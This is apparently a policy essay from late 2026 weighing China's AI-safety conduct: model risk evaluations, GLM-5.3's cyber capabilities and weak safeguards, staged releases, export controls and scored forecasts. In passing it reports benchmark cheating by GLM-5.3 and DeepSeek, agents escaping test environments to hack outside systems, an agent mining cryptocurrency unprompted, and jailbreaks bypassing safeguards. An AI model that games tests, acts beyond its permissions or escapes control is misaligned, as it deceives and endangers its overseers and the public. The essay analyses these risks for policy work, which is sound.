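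### What the monitor found in 2026

In its first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, Concordia found that the highest risk index on record had risen over the previous year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. Models that reason step by step before answering were much more capable than others but only about as safe, which helps explain the increase.

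The report for the first quarter of 2026 was more mixed. Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers can train a model to refuse requests they can list in advance, but it's harder to list everything an agent might do on its own during a long task. Chinese regulators also already test for refusals, though mostly on other subjects.

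In August Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, a much larger jump than any in the 2025 report, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, so changes to the tests could account for part of the increase. But much stronger models also came out that summer, and tests by other evaluators independently suggest that the danger from cyberattacks grew.

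### Chinese and American models compared

In the 2025 data, the best American models were clearly safer than the Chinese ones, but some American models were not. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in all four areas. They were also the only families that always scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of 31 methods for getting around a model's refusals. Misuse risk spiked early for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, then fell. The index for biological risks rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan. The sharp increase in loss-of-control risk that Concordia singled out was in Grok, made by the American company xAI.

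Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones on average in 2025, but they scored notably worse on biological risks. This comparison doesn't cover models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. An article in Lawfare cites research from May 2026 that found that removing safeguards from open-weight models is quick and easy.

The November 2026 assessment compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. V4 Pro had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best closed model and the best open-weight model in every area. It was much safer than its April predecessor, and with guardrails it did at least as well as comparable open-weight models. It was less prone than its predecessor to manipulating people on harmful topics, but more prone to it than the other models.

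Chinese models are probably less dangerous than American ones at any given moment, because they are less capable. Another article in Lawfare reports that a joint US–UK evaluation found Kimi K3 roughly level with American frontier models from six months earlier. But anyone can download Kimi K3, while American companies can still change the safeguards on their closed models or cut off a customer. So a less capable model can still add more risk.

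### What other evaluators found

Outside evaluators have focused on cyberattacks, and in autumn 2026 they mostly tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests of the model and summarises those of CAISI, the American government's testing body. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers tests by the security firm Irregular. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes an evaluation that Japan's AI Safety Institute published on October 30. CAICT's 2025 tests covered 15 older coding models.

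| Evaluator | Its interest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Belongs to the ministry responsible for China's AI industry | Of 15 Chinese coding models, 9 were medium risk and 2 high risk |
| CAISI | Part of the department that sets US chip controls | GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model |
| Anthropic | Competes with Zhipu and favours tighter chip controls | GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself and has weak safeguards |
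| Irregular | Works on AI security, so gains from attention to AI attacks | GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | A public body in a country allied with the US | GLM-5.3 was more than twice as able to develop attack code as its predecessor |

The four evaluators that tested GLM-5.3 have different interests, but they agree that it is a strong hacking tool. Zhipu, its developer, advertises this. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports Zhipu's own scores on a test of exploiting real software flaws, which were 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and 24.4 percent for its predecessor. Since the developer, its American competitor and a foreign government body all describe the model in much the same way, there is little reason to suspect any of them of bias on this point.

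Assessments differ more on how close GLM-5.3 is to the frontier. Zhipu reported that it scored 84.5 percent on another test, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5, but Irregular found that it still trailed the leading models. A model can be excellent at analysing one flaw and much worse at a long attack in which one early mistake ruins the later steps. Cheating can also inflate benchmark scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this happened in Irregular's tests, and that Irregular also found the model violated instructions in separate evaluations. Concordia noticed milder cheating in DeepSeek's model, which sometimes looked up answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment.

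The sharpest disagreement is about safeguards. Zhipu said it had protected GLM-5.3 in several layers, by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks (ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model had no meaningful safeguards, because simple techniques bypassed them in most of the simulated attacks. The same attacks failed against Claude. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison, but its criticism of GLM-5.3 resembles what Concordia found when it attacked a DeepSeek model in a test DeepSeek paid for. Zhipu may also have built all the layers it described, but screening and monitoring work only where someone runs them, and a criminal who downloads the model won't run them.

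CAICT's results are especially credible because they were embarrassing for Chinese companies. AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise got working attack code from the models in about a third of attempts, and that the models rejected fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced attempts to trick them. CAICT published this in November 2025, so a state body knew about the weakness nine months before GLM-5.3 appeared. No Chinese regulator has publicly required developers to fix it before a release.

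Chinese developers themselves publish very few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found results for 31 of them. Only nine models had results published by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Counting by model makes the companies look worse than counting by company, since many of the 857 were probably small or minor versions. The companies may also have run tests without publishing the results.

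### Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a limited group first and to the public later, so that people can find and reduce its dangers in between. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and at first gave it only to trusted partners (ChinaTechNews, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). Five days later it opened paid access through its own servers, at the same price as the previous model (钛媒体, *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*). On August 28 it released the weights. Zhipu said it had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026).

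A Concordia researcher said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. Alongside the delay, Zhipu was helping developers fix software flaws. Since its previous model, Zhipu and more than ten security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, and were reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases.

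Two weeks is not much time for developers to fix flaws in operating systems and browsers, though, or for users to install the updates. Anthropic used a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview for the same purpose, and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws. But Anthropic has never released the weights, so it can still restrict the model if a new danger appears. Zhipu gave up that option on August 28. CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and the Japanese institute all published their findings after that date, when they could only warn people.

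The delay probably cost Zhipu very little. The company was already selling access to the full model on August 19, and for nine days customers had to buy it from Zhipu because no other company could download and host the model. Zhipu also released the weights of a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, during the delay (TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026)).

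The licence does even less to prevent misuse. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, and large cloud companies are among the users least likely to misuse it. The clause makes more sense as a way for Zhipu to keep some control over its biggest potential hosting competitors.

Safety is still the best explanation for the extra two weeks, since Zhipu could have released everything on the first day, as Chinese companies often do. But a delay that short was easy for a company to accept. Nothing public suggests that the government ordered it. Zhipu knew that officials were considering restrictions, though, because the Commerce Ministry had consulted it that summer, and it may have wanted to show that companies could manage the danger themselves.

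### Moonshot's curbs on Kimi

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17. Three days later it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, but it still planned to release the weights by July 27 (Scientific American). The 2.8-trillion-parameter model ranked in the top three on one international index, behind two Claude models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Concordia AI reported that by late October Moonshot had curbed Kimi's help with offensive cyber work.

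Moonshot can enforce such curbs on its own service and train later models to refuse more requests, but it can't change the copies of K3 that people already have. The model's size offers some protection, because running 2.8 trillion parameters takes far more hardware than most criminals own, though they could rent the hardware or use a careless hosting company.

Moonshot's motive is harder to establish than Zhipu's. The company had a safety reason to act, since a series of incidents that summer had shown agents breaking out of test environments and hacking outside systems. In September US agencies accused it of copying American models, and the possibility of American restrictions gave it a commercial reason to show foreign customers that it was responsible. The Chinese government had reasons to welcome the curbs, but no published rule required them. Because safety and commercial interest both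 favoured the curbs, it is hard to tell from them which mattered more to Moonshot.

### Why companies keep releasing the weights

Chinese developers have strong commercial reasons to keep their models open. Graylin and colleagues found that text models earn little inside China, so companies increasingly depend on foreign customers. A company that is short of chips can release its models' weights and let others supply the computing power to run them. Laboratory leaders said they had faced no government pressure to close their models and described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business choice.

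By contrast, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make the world dependent. It compares the strategy to the spread of Huawei's cheap network equipment. The committee wants the US to build its own alternative, so it has a reason to present the releases as a plan. But Beijing does benefit from them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* points out that openness widens the market for Chinese AI chips and spreads Chinese technical standards to developing countries.

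Both accounts can be right, because a government that likes what its companies are doing has no need to order it. Open weights are therefore a good test of whether China is a viable partner, since stopping the release of a dangerous model would hurt a company's sales and weaken Xi's offer to share AI with poorer countries. Beijing hasn't yet publicly stopped such a release.

Beijing could take the danger seriously and still keep weights open. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers, and a cheap model that finds flaws is valuable to organisations that can't afford an American one. Jamestown also sees signs that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", which would presumably put stricter conditions on riskier models, so that most could stay open while regulators held back the most dangerous. This is sensible, and much closer to what engagement advocates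 hoped for than a complete ban on open weights.

### The export controls

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included licences, and officials said they might treat the theft or leaking of Chinese model technology as a national security offence (RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026)). According to CNAS (2026), the options also included barring public release. In October Beijing announced draft controls, which CNAS saw as a possible shift away from open weights, though Concordia AI concluded that they did not mean the end of them.

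An export control could reduce catastrophic risk even if officials wrote it for another reason. A licensing rule that covered open weights would require developers to get permission before posting a model online, and officials could then block dangerous ones. It isn't clear that they now have a power designed for this. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that the State Council needs explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of high-risk AI.

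A rule meant to prevent catastrophes would still differ from one meant to protect technology. The catastrophe rule would depend on what a model can do, so it might block a mediocre model that was unusually good at designing viruses and allow an excellent translation model. It would also apply inside China, since a Chinese criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign one. A rule to protect technology would restrict the most advanced models but not limit their use within China.

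Most of the evidence suggests that China is considering the restrictions to protect its technology. The Commerce Ministry led the discussions, which also covered chip technology and training data. OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026) describes the aim as preventing Western acquisition and technology transfer. Washington had set an example on June 12, when it blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5. The host of Trivium China's podcast said the two governments' restrictions were leaving Chinese developers less and less room. But a contributor to DigiChina's forum thought it unclear whether the plans were driven by fears about alignment or about leaking know-how.

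Export controls are the only restraint considered here that the Chinese government itself has proposed. They are also the hardest to explain as a response to concern about catastrophe, though that judgement could change if the final text ties licences to tests for dangerous abilities.

### Verdict: partly fulfilled by companies, not fulfilled by the government

If China is a viable partner, it should show some restraint even when that puts it at a disadvantage. Chinese companies have shown a little. Zhipu delayed a release and Moonshot limited what Kimi will do, but both companies had already begun selling their models' most dangerous abilities, and both models' weights can be downloaded. The government has not publicly stopped or delayed any model because it was dangerous. The *Lawfare* article predicts that both governments will stop tolerating open models that are good at hacking, perhaps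 within months, but that can't be tested yet.

Zhipu's two-week delay wasn't the commercially painful kind that the first section treated as strong evidence, because the government didn't impose it and Zhipu kept selling the model. The absence of such a delay counts against the thesis and, with that section's illustrative probabilities, would lower the estimate for action at home from 54% to 46%. But the absence is partly due to the lack of a binding rule, which has already lowered the estimate once, so about 50% is fairer. Still, GLM-5.3 was a real opportunity for Beijing to act, and the next open-weight model with comparable abilities in biology would be a more serious one.

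## Did the sceptics predict better?

Sceptics had the easier prediction to make, because they mostly predicted that Beijing would refuse limits on its AI, and rival powers rarely accept such limits. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the "prevailing assumption" is that cooperation on frontier risks is impossible. By early December 2026 China had accepted no binding limit, so the sceptics were right about the main outcome, but their explanations of why Beijing would refuse have less support.

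### The forecasts

Chris McGuire made the fullest sceptical case just before the May 2026 summit. He was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration. His article contains five claims to score:

- Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith.
- It uses safety talks to seek technology that would help it catch up.
- It will refuse meaningful limits as long as it thinks it can catch up.
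- It would probably break an agreement, and nobody could verify one.
- Human control of nuclear weapons is "likely a class of one", because there is no other military capability where both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

McGuire bases these claims on his belief that China's leaders fear falling further behind more than they fear terrorists with a dangerous model. In May he estimated that China was eight months behind. He accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist built a biological weapon with AI, and that they will eventually have to cooperate. He repeated the forecast on September 24 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, calling an agreement to govern AI development "exceedingly unlikely" under current conditions.

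Other sceptics made narrower claims. In May, Semafor quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal as seeing a "likelihood" that talks would involve intellectual property theft. In July, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026) warned against any agreement, which is more a policy judgement than a forecast of what Beijing will do.

Two September forecasts had a deadline, because they concerned Xi's visit to Washington that month. ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) stated its forecast in its title. In ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, thought the two governments might each take steps of their own and possibly share more information. But he considered concrete joint steps unlikely, and said that progress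 "might also need some accident or crisis".

### Good faith

McGuire's main evidence of bad faith is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. Engagement advocates don't dispute this, and the Carnegie Endowment conceded in May 2026 that the meeting "failed to deliver meaningful progress".

Seth Center, the former State Department official who led the American team in that dialogue, offers a different explanation. He told ChinaTechNews that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" doesn't work for an issue as new and fluid as AI. Several Chinese agencies also share responsibility for AI, which made it hard for the Americans to know whom to negotiate with. Diplomats who stick to talking points are poor negotiating partners, but they may do so because nobody at home has authorised them to say more, not out of bad faith.

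American officials tried to solve this problem in 2026. They wanted a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate, and at least one round of dedicated AI talks before Xi's visit. After many delays, they got AI onto the agenda of the trade talks instead. A government might stall like this because it is insincere or because it is disorganised. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks China may be ready to create a Party "leading group" on AI, which would put one body in charge. If China did this and its negotiators still recited scripts, McGuire's explanation would be much more plausible.

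### Access to technology

If China saw AI talks mainly as a way to loosen chip export controls, the May summit gave it a good opportunity to ask. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joined the American delegation at the last minute. But according to CSIS, US Trade Representative Greer said there were no discussions of the controls.

MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the silence partly to Beijing's "reduced urgency" as China tries to become self-sufficient. Chinese regulators were themselves blocking purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips that spring. An adviser to China's government told ChinaTechNews that Beijing may no longer feel the need to link AI talks to chip supplies, now that Chinese companies have released several impressive models. McGuire's claim therefore describes 2024 better than 2026.

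But Greer described only one meeting, and only from the American side. China can raise chips in the trade talks without mentioning AI safety, and it complained there about new American trade restrictions in November. China might also want knowledge more than hardware. In technical talks about dangerous models, Chinese officials would learn something about what American laboratories can do.

But some Americans want talks for the same reason. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, as saying that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She also mentioned learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A government can want a meeting both to learn secrets and to reduce risk.

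Blumenthal's forecast of theft is harder to check, since successful theft would be secret. American officials allege that China sends spies to unofficial AI dialogues. In September, US agencies also described distillation campaigns, but these targeted companies' models and didn't need a dialogue.

### Limits and unverifiable promises

McGuire's forecast about limits has come true, but possibly not for the reason he gave. He predicted that China would refuse them, and no American official is known to have asked China to accept any. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump was still warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

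Under these conditions, the lack of a binding limit is almost no evidence about whether Beijing is willing. If a willing Chinese government had a 95% chance of ending 2026 without a limit and an unwilling one had a 99% chance, someone who started out 50% confident that Beijing was willing would drop only to 49%.

China hasn't made an agreement that restricts its AI models, so nobody can yet test whether it would break one. McGuire says such an agreement would be "impossible to verify". Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, replies that a pact could rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust. This answers only part of the objection, because if a Chinese model crossed a warning line, Washington would still need a way to check whether anyone had applied the brakes.

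McGuire's own history of arms control suggests a partial solution. He writes that before 1987 the US and the Soviet Union verified their treaties almost entirely with their own intelligence. This was possible because the treaties limited things that satellites could see. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the large data centre, which is hard to hide and uses a lot of electricity. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would therefore be easier to check than a ban on a dangerous ability. But it would be cruder, because a fairly small model might still be good at designing viruses.

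### Is nuclear command a class of one?

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI would be a second case if China confirmed it. Lawder and Chiacu quote Bessent as saying AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which goes well beyond nuclear weapons.

Even then, McGuire might be right in substance. He argued that the two countries wouldn't give up the military advantages of AI anywhere else, and they would give up very little by requiring a person to be involved in launching a major operation. To prove him wrong, the two governments would have to renounce something their generals want, such as drones that pick their own targets.

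### China's arms-control record

McGuire argues that Beijing would treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which it distrusts. He cites leading Chinese military strategists who call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who believe that concessions to the US weakened the Soviet Union. He also says China has a poor record of keeping its commitments, but gives no examples.

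China does avoid limits on its nuclear weapons. It has more than 600 warheads, while the US and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that this gap gives Beijing less reason to accept a cap. China traditionally refused to negotiate until the other two had made deep cuts. It last held arms-control talks with the US in November 2023.

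Xi's language changed slightly in November 2026. Before the three-way summit in Shenzhen, he repeated that nuclear weapons should eventually be destroyed but left out the usual demand for deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump was less encouraging that morning, telling Fox News that when he asks China to stop building warheads, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 of his own, which he said would be "a hard thing" to do.

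China has accepted some limits while far behind. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after 45 nuclear tests, when the US had carried out more than a thousand. This fits poorly with McGuire's argument that a trailing state doesn't let a treaty constrain a critical technology until it has given up the race. It doesn't quite contradict him, because he was writing about treaties between two countries, and the test ban has never taken effect. China also completed a last series of tests before it signed, and the US now alleges that it has resumed testing, but Beijing was willing to sign a ban that applied equally to everyone.

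The nuclear record is more relevant to some AI dangers than to others. A cap on warheads mainly protects a country from its rival. A rule against building AI that escapes human control would also protect the country that obeys it, because such an AI could harm the country that built it. China's refusal to cap its arsenal is therefore a better guide to how it would treat limits on military AI than to how it would treat limits on uncontrollable AI.

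This distinction matters only if Chinese leaders believe they could lose control of AI. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that many people in China find warnings about this remote and distinctly Western, and that Beijing relies on strict state control. If an AI went rogue, the government could shut it down, cut off the internet and arrest those responsible. Officials who are confident that this would work have little reason to accept a treaty for their own protection.

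McGuire adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. By his account, American and Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantive before that crisis, but within nine months of it the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Jiang's remark about an accident or crisis is consistent with this view. The incident channel is a modest counterexample, because Washington and Beijing agreed to set it up without first coming close to war. But the channel still isn't known to work, and it doesn't place any limits on either country.

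### Five explanations of the same conduct

Sceptics and advocates mostly look at the same speeches, documents and meetings. At least five motives could explain this evidence, and some probably operate together.

Chinese leaders may be sincerely worried about AI, and China has had scares of its own. In 2025, Alibaba revealed that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being told to, according to ChinaTechNews. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, recently said that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement.

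Status is another possible motive. David Sacks, who studies Asia at the Council on Foreign Relations, expected Xi to use the Shenzhen meetings to demonstrate that China "has arrived as a peer of the United States" (Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026)). Xi will seek another term as Party leader in 2027, so that message is also useful to him at home.

If Beijing mainly wants influence over the rules, it will probably care more about organisations where it has many supporters than about talks with Washington. A September essay on AI risks by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, fits that pattern. He promised more cooperation, especially with developing countries, but didn't mention talks with the US.

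Beijing could also be hedging against an American lead by using talks to learn about American systems or slow their development. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports Bessent's similar view that China wants to discuss guardrails because the US is ahead. Chen's essay also warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons.

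Finally, China may simply have been reacting to Claude Mythos. Chow reports that high-level concern rose in both countries after the model appeared. But Mythos can't explain the Chinese documents from 2024 and 2025 on loss of control.

The table gives one observation for each motive that the other four would not lead anyone to expect.

| Motive | Distinctive observation |
|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Beijing blocks a profitable Chinese model because it could help make a biological weapon, and doesn't advertise the decision abroad |
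| Status | Beijing accepts a public meeting with Washington but declines a confidential one with the same agenda |
| Influence over rules | Beijing holds back from a rule it likes until the UN or its own AI organisation adopts it |
| Hedging against a US lead | Beijing loses interest in mutual limits once Chinese models overtake American ones |
| Reaction to Mythos | Beijing's interest stays confined to cyberattacks and fades once Chinese companies have fixed their software |

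Nobody outside the Chinese government is known to have observed any of these five things, but there is weaker evidence. Beijing kept talking as its companies' models improved, which counts a little against hedging, though those models have not overtaken the American ones. It also let Zhipu release GLM-5.3, which counts a little against sincere concern. A desire for status and influence would explain the diplomacy well, but it doesn't explain well why a standards committee would tell Chinese engineers how models evade shutdown.

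### Would a wider American lead bring an agreement?

McGuire wants the US to keep talking to China while applying "maximum pressure" through export controls. He estimates that closing loopholes in the controls could widen the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24. In his view, Beijing would then conclude that it couldn't catch up and would fear what American models might do to it, so it would see even modest limits on those models as worth negotiating for. He thinks it would keep its side of the bargain because the US could use its superior AI to detect and punish cheating.

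The plan relies on China's shortage of computing power. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much computing power as American firms this year. ChinaTechNews cites an estimate that China has access to about one-seventh as much as the US. The gap between what China produces and what it has access to suggests that Chinese developers depend heavily on foreign chips.

McGuire's best precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the US 846. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted those terms because he had decided his country couldn't afford to continue the arms race. But the two sides were roughly equal when they agreed to most of the treaties McGuire lists. SALT II, START and New START all set identical caps. So his history suggests two routes to an agreement, one of which is to let China catch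 up. He rejects that route because it would gamble American security on China's goodwill. That is a reasonable argument about risk, but it doesn't show that only a wider American lead would produce an agreement.

China's nuclear conduct is also a problem for his plan. The US has had a far larger arsenal for decades, and China responded by building more warheads and staying away from negotiations. McGuire could answer that a few hundred warheads are enough to deter an attack, whereas a model two years out of date might not deter anyone, so a wide US lead in AI would frighten Beijing more than the US lead in warheads has. But a frightened government might also do all it can to catch up.

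The US would also have to accept limits, and the further ahead it was, the less it would want them. Trump's reluctance to give up 2,000 warheads illustrates the difficulty.

Critics of the plan argue that pressure makes China less willing to talk. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports Paul Triolo's view that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical dialogue "harder, not easier". The journalist Sebastian Mallaby calls the chip export controls "an act of aggression" and would consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. Engagement advocates such as Singer reject that exchange.

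The history of the talks partly supports the critics, because export controls contributed to Beijing's early reluctance to discuss AI, and arms sales to Taiwan ended the nuclear talks. But China went to Geneva while the controls were in place, and Xi offered cooperation in Shenzhen just after Washington tightened them. Pressure seems to delay talks without preventing them. Nobody has evidence on whether it makes China more willing to accept limits.

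Washington hasn't really tried maximum pressure. According to a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations for November 19, a House committee found that the US had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months. *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (Dent, 2026) calls that week's new controls the most serious effort yet to close the loopholes but says significant ones remain. In September, McGuire himself put the American lead at six months to a year, so it had not clearly grown since May.

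### Verdict: partly fulfilled

| Source | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, May 2026 | No good-faith negotiation | Talks, but no serious offer to test them | Not yet testable |
| McGuire, May 2026 | China will use safety talks to seek technology | No chip discussion at the May summit, and no public sign of it in later AI talks | Not fulfilled |
| McGuire, May 2026 | China will refuse meaningful limits | No limits, though nobody is known to have proposed any | Fulfilled |
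| McGuire, May 2026 | China would break an agreement | No agreement to break | Not yet testable |
| McGuire, May 2026 | Nuclear command is "likely a class of one" | China has not confirmed a wider rule | Not yet testable |
| Semafor (Blumenthal), May 2026 | Talks will probably involve theft | No public evidence either way | Not yet testable |
| Dodge and Hochberg, July 2026 | AI arms control would be disastrous | No agreement to judge | Not yet testable |
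| ChinaTechNews, September 2026 | No slowdown agreed in Washington | None agreed | Fulfilled |
| ChinaTechNews (Jiang), September 2026 | Concrete joint steps are unlikely | An incident channel on paper, but no working group | Partly fulfilled |

The two forecasts the sceptics got completely right were both that something wouldn't happen, and both were easy to make. Trump and Beijing had each dismissed a slowdown before the Washington summit. Sheehan, an engagement advocate, had also called binding agreements a long shot two years before McGuire wrote, so the forecast about them doesn't show that the sceptics predicted better.

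The two sides disagree much more about why Beijing behaves as it does, and the sceptics have not been more accurate about that. Events in 2026 tested only one claim about motive, that China would use safety talks to get chips, and it held up badly. Most of the other claims will stay untested until an American president offers to limit something the US wants to build if China does the same.

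## What observations would count against the claim?

Few people on either side of this argument have said what would change their minds. Sheehan comes closest among the engagement advocates, since he says the US should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety for chips. Without commitments like that, people can fit almost any event to the view they already hold.

Each test below has a threshold, a date and a public source. Some thresholds are arbitrary. A reasonable person might give Beijing 60 days instead of 90 to respond to a dangerous model, but should choose the number before the model appears.

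### Will Beijing keep talking?

Even the weakest version of the claim, that Beijing will talk, could still fail in 2027. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published an account of the AI session they had planned for November. If Washington publicly proposes dates for another session and none has taken place by June 30, 2027, advocates should concede that this version is doubtful too.

MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials and technical experts to attend together, because the Geneva meeting lacked that mix. They mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Party's top leadership body. A Chinese delegation that again included nobody who tests or regulates models would still satisfy the weakest version of the claim, but it would count against any hope of useful technical exchange.

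The second test is whether talks survive a quarrel over chips or Taiwan. Beijing kept talking after the chip rules of November 2026, but Xi was hosting a summit that week and had reasons to avoid a public dispute. A large arms sale to Taiwan when no summit was under way would be a harder test. A suspension of a few weeks might only be a protest, so six months is a fairer threshold. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the two countries can sustain talks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Their model is the forum where the two militaries discuss safety at sea. If the AI dialogue met those conditions and Beijing still suspended it for six months, advocates could no longer blame poor design.

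Third, it would count against the claim if China had a serious AI incident and Beijing didn't report it through the incident channel. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, gives reasons to worry that this might happen. Nobody answered American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after a Chinese fighter and a US surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left a military phone line unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023.

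This test is fair only once the channel is running, so the first thing to look for is a statement from both governments by June 30 that they have exchanged a test message. After that, it should count against Beijing if a Chinese system causes serious damage abroad, US officials say a month later that they received no warning, and Beijing doesn't contradict them.

Beijing might answer that it hadn't known about the incident. That would be hard to believe if someone had misused a chatbot. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists Chinese rules that require companies to promptly stop any illegal content or misuse they find and inform the authorities. Beijing's claim would be more plausible if an agent had escaped its developer's control, a case those rules don't clearly cover.

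### Will Beijing reduce risks at home?

China can make its own models safer without American consent, so a failure to do so is much harder to blame on Washington.

The most revealing test would be whether Chinese authorities respond when a Chinese company releases the weights of a dangerous model. Suppose two evaluators, at least one of them Chinese, find that the model has crossed a published danger threshold, such as the red line for biological weapons in Shanghai AI Lab's framework. If no Chinese authority responds publicly within 90 days, that should count heavily against the claim that Beijing is reducing catastrophic risks at home. A formal warning or a new condition on future releases would suffice. At least one evaluator should be Chinese so that nobody can dismiss the finding as an American smear.

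The claim would also be weaker if Zhipu announced a self-training model and no state body had required tests or set conditions by the end of 2027. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". TC260 and Xue Lan have both warned about recursive self-improvement, so Beijing would have ignored its own warning the first time it applied.

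The last domestic test is easier for Beijing to pass. TC260 would need to publish a draft standard for evaluating whether models can help with biological weapons or escape human control. It has released a version of its framework every September, so September 30, 2027 is a natural deadline. A draft would prove little because it wouldn't bind anyone, but failing to produce one within three years of the first framework would be a bad sign.

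### Will Beijing accept mutual limits?

The action plan that Trump and Xi promised is an early test of the claim. According to jacquesthibs, Bessent says that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military AI decisions, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China has confirmed neither. It should count against the claim if Washington asks for a sentence on military AI in the plan and the published version doesn't contain one, or if Beijing blocks the plan and there is no text by June 30.

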